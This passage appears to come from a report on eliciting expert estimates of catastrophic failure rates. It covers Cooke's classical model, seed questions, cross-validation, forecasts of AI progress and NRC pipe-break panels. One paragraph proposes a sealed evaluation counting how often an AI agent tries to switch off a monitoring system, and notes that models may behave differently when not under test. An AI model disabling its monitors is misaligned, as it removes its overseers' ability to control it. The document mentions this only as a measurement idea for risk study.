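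The analyst also has to choose between a uniform background, which is flat on an ordinary scale, and a log-uniform one, which is flat on a logarithmic scale. Hanea and Nane's rule of thumb is to use the log-uniform background when the experts' answers span more than four orders of magnitude. For rare failures, this choice can affect the result more than the experts' answers do.

Suppose expert A's percentiles for the invented technology's yearly failure rate are 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and expert B's are 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. With a log-uniform background, B is more informative, scoring 0.75 against A's 0.16, because B's range covers two orders of magnitude and A's covers four. With a uniform background, A scores 3.43 and B only 0.52, because A's values are all close together near zero. A uniform background therefore favours whichever expert gives the lowest failure rates. It also puts the bottom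 of the intrinsic range at about −10⁻⁴, a negative failure rate. Excalibur, the standard software for the method, cannot fix a range in advance, so the analyst would have to cut off the impossible negative part by hand.

### Turning scores into weights

An expert's unnormalised weight is the product of the two scores, provided that the accuracy score reaches a cut-off α:

weight = statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy ≥ α, and 0 otherwise

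Dividing by the panel's total makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose that on ten seeds expert A has an accuracy of 0.83 and an average information score of 0.8, while expert B has 0.39 and 1.2. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.664 for A and 0.468 for B, so A gets 59% of the weight and B gets 41%. A third expert, C, with an accuracy of 0.0018 and an information score of 2.4, would get only 0.4% of the weight despite being three times as informative as A. Narrow ranges cannot make up for a very poor accuracy score, because accuracy scores can differ by many orders of magnitude, whereas the information scores of 322 experts in Hanea and Nane's older studies all lay between 0.25 and 3.81.

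The prior is then the weighted average of the experts' distributions, with C left out. A gives a 5% probability to a failure rate above one in 10,000 a year, and B gives it 50%. The pooled probability is 0.59 × 5% + 0.41 × 50%, or about 24%.

These are global weights, which use each expert's average information score over all the seed questions and stay the same for every question. Item weights instead use the expert's information score on each question, so an expert who knows little about one question can give a wide range and lose influence on that question only. Equal weights ignore the scores.

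| Weighting | Expert A | Expert B | Pooled probability of a rate above one in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on A | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| Item weights, uniform background | 93% | 7% | 8% |
| Global weights | 59% | 41% | 24% |
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| Item weights, log-uniform background | 32% | 68% | 36% |

The experts' answers are the same in every row, so the background alone moves the item-weighted probability from 36% to 8%. The analyst should therefore choose the background before seeing any answers. Item weights also rely on experts recognizing which questions they know less about. In 74 professional studies that Hanea and Nane rescored, item weights produced a more informative pooled distribution than global weights 57% of the time, but a more accurate one only 21% of the time. Cooke and Goossens use global weights unless item weights do much better.

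### Choosing the cut-off

A cut-off is part of the mathematical argument that experts maximise their long-run expected weight by giving their true beliefs, but the argument does not determine its value. Some analysts use 0.05. Others score the pooled distribution as if it were another expert and choose the cut-off that maximises its score. Practitioners confusingly call this pooled distribution the "decision maker".

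To optimise the cut-off, the analyst pools all the experts and scores the pool on the seed questions, again multiplying accuracy by information. The analyst then drops the least accurate expert, recalculates the weights and scores the new pool, repeating these steps until only the most accurate expert is left. The analyst then chooses the cut-off whose pool scored highest.

This often leaves very few experts with any weight. In 15 of Cooke and Goossens's 45 panels, a single expert received all of it. They suggest telling a worried client that an expert with zero weight isn't necessarily worthless, because other experts have already contributed what that expert knows.

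One of their cases shows that this is not always the reason. In a Dutch study of office rents, one portfolio manager, with an accuracy of 0.33, received all the weight. Combining this manager with a colleague who had scored 0.02 would have given a better pool, but any cut-off low enough to include that colleague would also have included another who had scored 0.15. When the analysts removed the 0.15 colleague from the panel, the pool's accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.74, even though that person's weight had been zero. Cooke and Goossens accept such results because searching freely for the best-scoring weights gave experts weights that did not generally reflect their performance and would have encouraged them to game the system.

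The benefit of optimising is also doubtful. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated panels of eight experts and tested the pools on new questions. Optimised weights did little or no better than equal weights, while performance weights without a cut-off reduced the forecasting error by 13% to 19%. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) notes that in many real studies the optimised pool is barely better than one with a 5% cut-off, and that analysts then prefer to keep more experts. When the target is a catastrophic failure rate, keeping more experts can also preserve the high rates that dominate the prior's mean. If optimisation eliminated expert B, the chance of a rate above one in 10,000 would fall from 24% to 5%, and the prior would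 lose almost all of those high rates.

### What ten seeds can show

Most classical-model studies use few seed questions. In the 45 that Calleo reanalysed, the number ranged from seven to 21, with a median of ten. That is enough to identify an expert who misses six answers out of ten, but not to rank experts who are roughly competent.

Hanea and Nane illustrate this with the scores of 0.83 and 0.39. Their two experts gave identical 90% ranges on all ten seeds and differed only in four medians. The lower-scoring expert got those four medians exactly right, but by convention a true answer equal to the median counts as falling below it, which made the split six below and two above. Hanea and Nane conclude that both experts are well calibrated and that the difference between their scores should not be given much importance. Under the weighting formula, however, the expert who scored 0.83 would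 get about twice the weight of the other if their information scores were equal.

The chi-square distribution is a poor approximation at this sample size. In Calleo's simulations with ten independent seeds, 2.9% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, rather than the expected 5%. Overconfident experts often score above 0.05. The table above shows that an expert whose 90% ranges miss four answers in ten can still score 0.10 if the misses fall evenly on both sides. Even with 30 independent seeds, only 23% of simulated experts scored below 0.05 when their ranges were 80% as wide as they should have been.

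The score also depends on the number of seeds. An expert with s = (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.39 on 10 seeds but 0.11 on 20 with the same proportions, because a larger sample is stronger evidence that the expert is miscalibrated. To compare experts from different studies, the analyst should therefore use the smaller number of seeds in the formula for both. Cooke has said that removing one seed from a typical study can change an expert's score by a factor of two or three.

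Seeds that share a cause carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If eight questions ask about terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, one worldwide surge can push all eight answers above an expert's median, and the formula counts this as eight separate errors. Calleo found that strong dependence could give up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts a score below 0.05. In three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, he estimated that 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates varied with the assumed pattern of dependence. Correcting the scores did not improve the simulated forecasts, because the uncorrected scores still mostly penalised the right experts. The correction matters more for deciding whether an expert with a low score is really poorly calibrated.

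For catastrophic failures, the most serious limitation is that the calibration score barely tests the upper tail. With ten seed questions, a calibrated expert would on average have only 0.5 true values above their 95th percentiles, too few to show whether those percentiles are accurate. The score also ignores the size of a miss, so a true value 1% above the expert's 95th percentile counts the same as one a thousand times above it. An expert could therefore earn a good score and still badly underestimate how high a failure rate might be.

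Other tests use the exact position of each true answer in the expert's distribution. Rongen and colleagues compared four of them with the chi-square score on 6,864 estimates from 49 studies. They recommend keeping chi-square as the default because the alternatives need an assumption about the distribution's shape between and beyond the stated percentiles, and that assumption can change the results considerably. One alternative, the continuous ranked probability score, also rewarded experts for giving ranges that were too wide.

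### How experts usually score

Most experts score poorly on statistical accuracy. Among 322 experts in the older Delft studies, 73% had an accuracy score below 0.05, and Rongen and colleagues found the same proportion among the 530 experts in their 49 studies. *Expert Elicitation*, a review by Colson and Cooke of 33 applications between 2006 and March 2015, reports that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. The proportion depends on the test. In Rongen and colleagues' data, 27% of experts scored above 0.05 with the chi-square test and 62% with the Cramér–von Mises test, which is less sensitive to overconfidence. Whichever test is used, the raw data show overconfidence, because far too many true answers fall in the experts' extreme ranges.

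Pooled distributions score much better. Hanea and Nane scored three pools from each of 74 studies, using equal weights, optimised global weights and optimised item weights respectively. Only 6.7% of these 222 pools scored below 0.05. Most of the improvement in accuracy does not require performance weights. In the 63 studies with at least ten seeds, the globally weighted pool was clearly more accurate than the equally weighted pool in 51%, clearly less accurate in 8% and not clearly different in the rest. The more consistent advantage of performance weighting was narrower distributions.

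These comparisons are biased toward performance weighting. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that such tests score the pool on the same seed questions used to set the weights, and by the same product of accuracy and information. Tests on questions held back from the weighting are fairer, but their results also depend on the choice of seed questions.

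When every expert scores badly, the formula can give nearly all the weight to the least bad one. In the political violence study that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts who had answered every seed scored below 0.001, yet one of them received 98% of the optimised weight. In the study of oil markets and economic growth, an expert with a score of 0.011 received all the weight. The weights add up to 1 however poor the panel is, so a reader who sees only the weights could mistake a panel that scored badly for one with an outstanding member.

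Excalibur has a "calibration power" setting that shrinks the differences between experts' scores by calculating them as if there were fewer seed questions. Cooke originally suggested reducing it for panels like these, but Hanea and Nane now think equal weights are a much better choice. A 5% cut-off would exclude every expert, which would at least indicate that the seed questions were unsuitable or that the panel cannot provide a reliable prior.

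### Why a yes-or-no question does not work

The standard model needs continuous quantities. "Will this technology cause a catastrophe by 2036?" has only two possible answers, so an expert cannot give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for it. The expert can give a probability, but if nothing happens, that single outcome provides almost no evidence about whether one in a thousand or one in a million was the better estimate.

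Cooke also proposed a version for yes-or-no events. Experts sort many events into bins labelled 10%, 20% and so on, and the analyst checks whether about 10% of the events in the first bin occurred. According to Hanea and Nane, this version needs many more seed questions, has seldom been used in practice and is missing from Excalibur. To check a bin for probabilities near one in a million, the analyst would need millions of resolved events. The analyst also can't score experts on continuous seeds and then apply the weights to a yes-or-no target, because the model requires all questions to be of one type.

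The usual solution is to ask for a rate or a count, but small counts also cause trouble. Hanea and Nane imagine asking how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. An expert whose median is one can only give zero as the 5th percentile, which, taken literally, implies a 5% chance of a negative number of reefs. The earlier question about a million system-years has the same problem. An expert whose median rate is one in a million would give a median of one failure, and a 5th percentile of 10⁻⁸ would correspond to a hundredth of a failure. Asking about ten billion system-years would make the three percentiles 100, 10,000 and a million failures.

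When experts answer zero, analysts often add a very small number, such as 10⁻⁸, so that the software will accept the answer. This is harmless when experts are estimating the percentage of reefs that are diseased, but for a catastrophic failure rate, 10⁻⁸ may be a serious claim about safety that the expert never made.

### Rational consensus

Cooke defends scoring as a way for people who disagree to settle on a number. He and Goossens distinguish three aims a panel might have. A census tries to represent the spread of opinion in a field. An American guide to earthquake hazards, for example, suggests that an outlier on a panel of five might deserve a weight of 1/100 rather than 1/5. A political consensus gives each interested group the same number of experts and the same weight. In a rational consensus, the group agrees on a method before anyone knows the result, then accepts that result as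 the group's answer, though members may privately go on believing something else.

To count as rational in this sense, the method has to satisfy four principles:

- **Scrutability:** reviewers can inspect all the data and reproduce the results. In practice, studies publish the experts' names and their answers but not who gave which answer.
- **Empirical control:** the analyst checks the experts' assessments against observations.
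- **Neutrality:** the method encourages experts to state their true opinions.
- **Fairness:** nobody judges the experts before seeing how they perform.

Anyone who later rejects the result has to show that the method broke one of these principles or that the list omits a necessary one. This rule appeals to regulators who expect the losing side to object, but it binds only people who accepted the principles.

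Cooke and Goossens concede that the classical model satisfies the principles but does not follow from them, and that other schemes might do as well or better. They have no scientific objection to equal weights if the equally weighted pool is acceptably accurate on the seed questions. The principles therefore support testing the experts more strongly than they support Cooke's formula, which multiplies a p-value by an information score.

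Some specialists reject differential weighting. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an objection by Bolger and Rowe that the weights are uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid. This is a good argument against weighting an expert who scored 0.83 differently from one who scored 0.39. It is a much weaker argument against giving less weight to an expert who scored 0.002, since choosing equal weights is also a decision and would ignore the evidence from that score.

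In an interview with Cooke in *Building on Foundations*, Nane and Hanea (2021) raised another criticism, that the model mixes incompatible ideas by using a classical significance test to build a subjective probability. Cooke replied that combining experts' judgments is an engineering problem, and that nobody refuses to ride a bicycle because its design cannot be derived from Newton's laws. That is a fair answer if the model works, so the evidence on its performance is all the more important.

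The other criticism was that seed questions do not represent the questions of interest. Cooke usually replies by describing two experts, one accurate and informative on the seeds and the other wildly overconfident, and asking whether the critic would weight them equally on the target question. If so, he says, the seeds have failed. Few people would weight them equally if the seeds and the target were both about pump failures, but the answer is less obvious when the target is a disaster that has never happened.

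## Choosing seed questions when the failure has no record

The classical model gives more weight on the target question to experts who answer the seed questions well. This makes sense only if performance on the seeds predicts performance on the target, which Hanea and Nane list among the model's main assumptions. An analyst can check this assumption for next year's pump failures by waiting a year, but nobody can check it for a catastrophe that has never happened. The analyst therefore needs seeds that resemble the catastrophe as closely as possible and a realistic view of how much they still differ from it.

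### Four types of seed

A domain seed comes from the same subject as the target, and an adjacent seed comes from a neighbouring one. The answer to a prediction seed becomes available only after the experts have responded. The answer to a retrodiction seed already exists, though the experts should not know it. Hanea and Nane rank the four combinations:

| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
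| **Domain** | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| **Adjacent** | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

In one of their examples, a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. The shares for 2015 to 2018 are domain prediction seeds if the only source is an official report due in December. In another example, confidential reports on salmonella outbreaks in Dutch provinces supply domain retrodiction seeds for a panel whose target concerns those provinces. The same seeds are adjacent if the target is the number of cases in the European Union.

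Sometimes no domain seeds exist. When a parasite turned up in a species of oyster it had not infected before, the analysts used seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. A similar problem arises for a catastrophe with no record. Last year's valve failures at a chemical plant are a domain seed for next year's valve failures, but at best an adjacent seed for a gas release that kills people outside the site. Hanea and Nane say researchers do not yet know how well experts extrapolate to adjacent subjects.

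Prediction seeds prevent experts from looking up the answers, as some members of the Australian aircraft panel did. Hanea and Nane want a facilitator present, if only by video call, while experts answer retrodiction seeds. With prediction seeds, however, the analyst can't calculate any weights until the answers arrive.

### Format and number

Seeds should have the same format as the target questions. Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to carry over to another, and they cite two studies in which experts who were better at stating percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. If the target question asks for failures per ten billion system-years, the seeds should also ask for counts over a large exposure, with the same three percentiles.

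Good seed questions also require judgement, not just memory, and make experts combine several uncertainties, like the target question. "How many valves failed in 2025?" mainly tests recall, whereas "How many valves will fail in 2027 at plants that changed their maintenance contractor in 2026?" makes the expert think about the valves, the contractors and the quality of the records.

Hanea and Nane advise analysts to write the seed questions with one or two specialists, who then cannot serve on the panel. The evidence dossier must not contain the answers. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, suggest describing the target as an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. This often brings to mind similar, unpublished measurements.

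Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, regardless of the number of target questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions. Both figures come from experience, not from experiments on experts' performance and fatigue. The higher figure seems wiser, since ten seeds can barely distinguish between competent experts. A panel on a catastrophic failure may have only a few target questions, which leaves time for 15 or 20 seeds.

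### Whether good seed scores carry over

The most direct test would be to wait until the answers to the target questions became known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that this is seldom possible, since clients commission panels precisely because they cannot observe the target. Colson and Cooke used cross-validation instead. They set aside some of the seeds, calculated the weights from the rest, and checked how well the weighted pool predicted the seeds left out.

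Their data came from 33 professional studies done between 2006 and March 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds each. In every study they used about 80% of the seeds to set the weights. With ten seeds, that means using eight, and there are 45 ways to choose them. For each choice they scored the performance-weighted and equally weighted pools on the remaining seeds, using the product of accuracy and information. Averaged over all the choices, performance weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 0.1% of the time.

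Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 42 of them, typically by a factor of 1.63. This advantage came entirely from narrower distributions. On the held-out seeds, the performance-weighted pools had an average accuracy score of 0.43, against 0.54 for the equally weighted ones. A perfectly calibrated assessor would average about 0.5, so both scores are respectable. Giving up a little accuracy for much narrower ranges is attractive when estimating the nitrogen in a river, but less so for a catastrophic failure, because the high rates that a narrower distribution might exclude can dominate the mean.

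The quality of the panel mattered more than its size or the number of seeds. In Colson and Cooke's data, the advantage of performance weighting was almost uncorrelated with the number of seeds in a study, but had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the accuracy of the study's best expert. There still had to be enough seeds to identify that expert. When the weights were based on only 20% of the seeds, performance weighting did better in just 19 of the 33 studies, which is consistent with chance.

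The weights for a single panel can also be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets and sea level had 20 experts and 16 seeds. Eight of the experts received weight under at least one of the 560 possible sets of 13 seeds. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports performance weighting as a method but cannot validate a particular panel's weights.

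### Clemen's criticism

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, raised the question of how the model performs outside its own seeds. Clemen removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing one. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win nine or more about 21% of the time, so Clemen saw no significant difference between the two.

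Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's results and found them correct, but objected that removing single seeds is unfair to performance weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate the problem with two experts who predict coin tosses. One gives heads a probability of 80% and the other 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the pool gives heads 50%. If the analyst removes one tail from the record, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The pool then gives heads 68%, leaving 32% for the tail it has to predict. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the recalculated pool always gives the removed toss a lower probability than the original pool's sensible 50%.

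Cooke also ran a different test on 13 older studies with at least 16 seeds each. He split each study's seeds in half and used each half to set the weights for predicting the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke gives the probability of this as 0.0012 if the two methods were equally good, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047. The result still favours his method, although the two comparisons from each study are not independent, since they involve the same experts.

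Lin and Cheng repeated the one-at-a-time test on larger sets of studies. According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weighting in a set of 28 studies but not in an expanded set of 40. Colson and Cooke doubt these results because some of the figures differ widely from those of the standard software. The later and larger tests support Cooke on ordinary questions, but he helped conduct them, so a replication by people with no stake in the method would be valuable.

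Wilson and Farrow, who studied the panels from before 2006, also raised the concern that an expert's performance might not be a persistent trait. If experts' scores differed because of luck, such as tiredness or an unfortunate choice of questions, it should not matter who gave which answer. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study, and scoring the resulting imaginary experts. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels, whereas luck alone would produce this result in two or three studies.

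This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than their colleagues across a set of seeds. Cooke and colleagues also treat it as evidence against equal weighting, which does not quite follow. Even when experts differ in skill, an equally weighted pool can do as well as a performance-weighted one, because their errors cancel or because ten seeds measure skill too roughly to give useful weights. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if the differences came from something particular to the seeds, the cross-validation results might not extend to the target questions.

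### The extrapolation gap

All these tests measure how well some seeds predict other seeds, not how well seeds predict the rate of a rare catastrophe. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) lists the subjects of the 33 studies, which include errors by air traffic controllers, enrolment in child health insurance and leaks from cast-iron gas pipes. A few panels dealt with disasters, such as eruptions of Vesuvius, but cross-validation could still score only the seeds.

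For one seed question, experts on a foodborne illness panel estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, or about one in 56. A failure rate of one in a million is more than 10,000 times lower. Someone who judges contamination rates well has probably learned from years of laboratory results, and nobody has had comparable practice with events that rare.

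Experts also cannot correct their estimates against a failure that never occurs, so an engineer could be wrong by a factor of 100 for an entire career without seeing any sign of it. The invented technology's 20 failure-free years barely distinguish an annual failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million. It would take about 30,000 such years to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

Seeds barely test the upper tail, even when many panels are combined. Across all 580 seeds from the 49 studies, about 29 true answers would fall above a perfectly calibrated pool's 95th percentiles, and fewer than one above its 99.9th. The existing data therefore cannot show who is good at judging a one-in-a-thousand chance, let alone whether that skill carries over to a new subject.

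An analyst can bring the seed questions closer to the unobserved failure by asking about increasingly rare events. The records of a large industry might include one fault that occurs once in 100 demands, another that occurs once in 10,000, and a third that occurs once in a million. If an expert's ranges contain the true answers for the common faults but miss by a factor of 50 for the rarest, the analyst has little reason to trust that expert's range for something rarer still. If the ranges contain the true answers at every level, the analyst has more reason to trust the expert, though the expert's accuracy on the unobserved failure is still untested.

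Seed questions can also be about precursors, which are lesser events on the path to the catastrophe, such as a crack that appears before a pipe ruptures. Asking how many cracks inspectors will find next year tests an expert's understanding of the first part of that path, but not their judgement of how often a crack leads to a rupture, which may be where the panel disagrees most.

A bad seed score is therefore more informative than a good one. An expert whose ranges are far too narrow for everyday faults is unlikely to be well calibrated about failures with no record, while an expert who scores well has done so only on easier questions. This is another reason to use seeds mainly to catch serious overconfidence, not to rank experts who all score well.

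### Seeds for a panel on AI

Suppose a panel has to estimate how many catastrophes AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, will cause per billion agent-hours. At least four kinds of seed are available:

| Seed | Usual type | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents that a named database will list for the next quarter | Prediction, domain or adjacent | Knowledge of how often lesser failures happen and come to light | Reporting habits can change the count |
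| Best score on a named benchmark by a set date | Prediction, adjacent | Judgement of how fast capabilities are improving | Says little about harm |
| Days from a model's release to the first report of its misuse | Either, adjacent | Understanding of attackers and of how people detect them | The first report may come too late to score |
| Result of a completed but unpublished safety evaluation | Retrodiction, domain or adjacent | Judgement of how models behave under test conditions | Some experts may already know the result |

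Questions about incident counts come closest to the target question's format, since both concern how many events will occur over a stated amount of use. Each question has to name the database, the severity of the incidents and the date of the count. The date matters because editors often add old incidents later. If the number of agent-hours is available, the experts can estimate a rate. Otherwise, their answers will combine the failure rate with growth in the use of AI, and an expert could score poorly by misjudging that growth.

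Questions about benchmark scores have clear answers on a fixed date, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides examples to follow. The median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. An analyst should avoid benchmarks on which models already score close to 100%, since they leave little to predict. Benchmark seeds are also far from independent, because one unexpectedly good model can raise the scores on many benchmarks at once.

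The time to the first misuse report is useful because it forces experts to think about people as well as software. The question might ask how many days will pass from the release of a named model to the first public report, by its developer or a government agency, that criminals have used it. The analyst needs to plan for no report appearing before the experts' weights are due. Suppose there is still no report when the count stops at 90 days. If an expert's 95th percentile is 60 days, the answer is above that percentile, so the analyst can score it. If the 95th percentile is 200 days, the analyst cannot tell which of the expert's percentile ranges the answer belongs in. Asking about an earlier model avoids this problem, but experts can look up its history more easily.

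Unpublished evaluations are probably the best of the four for testing knowledge of how an AI system might fail. A developer could run an agent 100,000 times in a simulated office and keep the results sealed while the panel estimates in how many runs the agent tried to switch off a monitoring system. Evaluators could also ask about rarer behaviours to create the ladder described above. The developer's employees would have to skip these questions or leave the panel. The simulation would also need to be realistic, because a model might behave differently in a real office.

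Four seeds of each kind would give a panel 16, just above Hanea and Nane's minimum. The mixture matters more than the exact number. Scoring experts only on benchmark questions would reward those who follow AI capabilities closely, whether or not they know anything about accidents, and an organiser could exploit this to favour one side. No mixture of these seeds would test how well experts judge the step from a contained incident to a catastrophe.

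### How forecasters of AI have scored

The best evidence on whether such seeds would identify the right experts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions, predicted both near-term developments and the chances of global catastrophes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers were known by mid-2025.

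Superforecasters and experts in the field both underestimated progress in AI. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to a gold-medal performance by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. For instance, they expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was.

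Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Scoring a classical-model panel only on the AI questions would probably have favoured the experts in the field, whereas scoring it on all the questions would have shown little difference between the groups.

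The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on these short-run questions and their estimates of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting the forecasters by accuracy would therefore have done little to settle their disagreement about the danger from AI. A panel should not expect near-term seed questions to reveal whether the optimists or the pessimists are right. The result does not prove that near-term skill is useless for judging long-term risk, because equally skilled people can disagree for other reasons.

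More recent forecasts also tended to be too cautious about AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, as did Todd. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

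A few forecasters expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very rapid AI development and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. Seed questions from this period would have penalised most experts for expecting too little progress and a few for expecting too much. Neither error shows whether an expert's estimate of catastrophic risk is too low or too high, since faster progress could bring better safeguards as well as more dangerous systems.

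AI systems could soon join such panels. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this skill declines on less traditional ones. Seed questions for AI systems would have to be about future events or unpublished results, because a system may have read the answer to a retrodiction question during training.

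## How nuclear regulators elicited frequencies for accidents without data

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to estimate frequencies for accidents that have never happened since it began work in 1975. The fullest example is its study of pipe breaks, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008). Twelve specialists estimated how often the cooling systems of American reactors would break open, including breaks larger than any that had ever happened.

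### From pipeline records to expert panels

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) estimated frequencies for a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), a break that drains a reactor's cooling water faster than the plant's normal supply can replace it. Nuclear plants had fewer than 200 reactor-years of experience at the time, so the analysts took most of their failure data from oil and gas pipelines and adjusted it for the length of pipe in a nuclear plant. This gave about three large breaks per 10,000 reactor-years. The analysts knew that the comparison was unfavourable to reactors, since pipelines have looser inspection standards and often fail because construction equipment hits them. NUREG-1150, a risk study of five American plants completed in 1990, kept these figures and updated them only for the years without a break since then. It used formal expert panels for other questions, and the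 principles that Hora and Iman published in 1989 come from that work.

In the 1990s, the European Commission and the NRC jointly ran panels on what happens after a release, such as how a radioactive plume spreads and how much of it settles on the ground. These panels did answer seed questions, because measurements of plumes already existed and the experts' answers could be scored against them. Cooke and Goossens included the panels in their database.

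In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each used experts to estimate the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed significantly. The sponsors set up a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. The committee concluded in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) that such differences came from the procedures rather than from technical disagreements. If the committee was right, two competent panels can give a regulator different estimates simply because their organisers ran them differently.

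The committee described four levels of study, each more complex and costly than the last, and NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) retains them. At Levels 1 to 3, an analyst or a team reviews the evidence and the competing models, then builds the distribution. At Level 4, several experts make separate assessments and a facilitator combines them. A Level 3 study includes three workshops, on the data, the alternative models and the preliminary results, and peer reviewers follow the work throughout.

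SSHAC studies at every level aim to represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations, meaning the best estimates, the shape of the distribution around them and the extremes that the evidence does not exclude. A SSHAC team asks whether an interpretation is defensible but, unlike Cooke's model, does not test whether the person proposing it has a good record.

In November 2024, Xing and Morrow turned the NRC's experience into general guidance, NUREG-2255, for subjects other than earthquakes. It has ten steps:

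1. Define the elicitation.
2. Form the panel.
3. Write a project plan.
4. Assemble the data and send it to the experts.
5. Familiarise the experts with the questions and refine them.
6. Train the experts and run a pilot.
7. Elicit their judgements.
8. Integrate the judgements.
9. Document the process and the results.
10. Have peer reviewers take part throughout.

Xing and Morrow want the result to represent the views of the technical community, which is slightly different from representing all defensible interpretations. A well-argued view that few specialists share might count for less under their wording. They leave guidance on weighting the experts to future work, so the NRC's general procedure still does not settle how to weight them, which Cooke's model was designed to do.

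### Breaks larger than any on record

NRC rules require a reactor's emergency cooling to cope with a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system. Engineers regard this as extremely unlikely, and the regulators wanted to know whether plants could be designed for a smaller break, so that more effort could go to more likely dangers. They needed the frequency of breaks of each size to decide. Earlier estimates had grouped all breaks wider than six inches together, although the largest pipes in most pressurised-water reactors are about 30 inches across.

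Regulators could not get reliable frequencies for medium and large loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs) from either of the usual methods. The operating record contained no such accidents. Computer models of crack growth could produce a frequency for any pipe, but they were very sensitive to their assumptions. In one example, switching between two plausible ways for the metal to fail changed the calculated probability of a rupture by up to five orders of magnitude.

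The NRC first tried the elicitation on its own staff. Nobody sat with the participants while they filled in the questionnaire, which made their answers worse, and many found it too difficult to make one estimate covering the next 35 years. The organisers therefore arranged face-to-face sessions and asked about three points in a plant's life: 25 years (the average age of the fleet at the time), 40 years and 60 years.

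For the real panel, they drew up a list of 55 qualified people, approached 25 and chose 12, each with at least 25 years of experience. Two came from European regulators, three from reactor vendors and owners' groups, and four worked mainly as NRC consultants. The other three had done research for the industry.

The panel defined six overlapping categories of break by the flow needed to replace the lost water, from more than 100 gallons a minute to more than 500,000. It made separate estimates for the two types of American reactor. A boiling-water reactor boils its cooling water inside the reactor vessel. A pressurised-water reactor keeps the water liquid and passes its heat to a second circuit through thousands of thin tubes in a steam generator. A ruptured tube can count as a small loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA).

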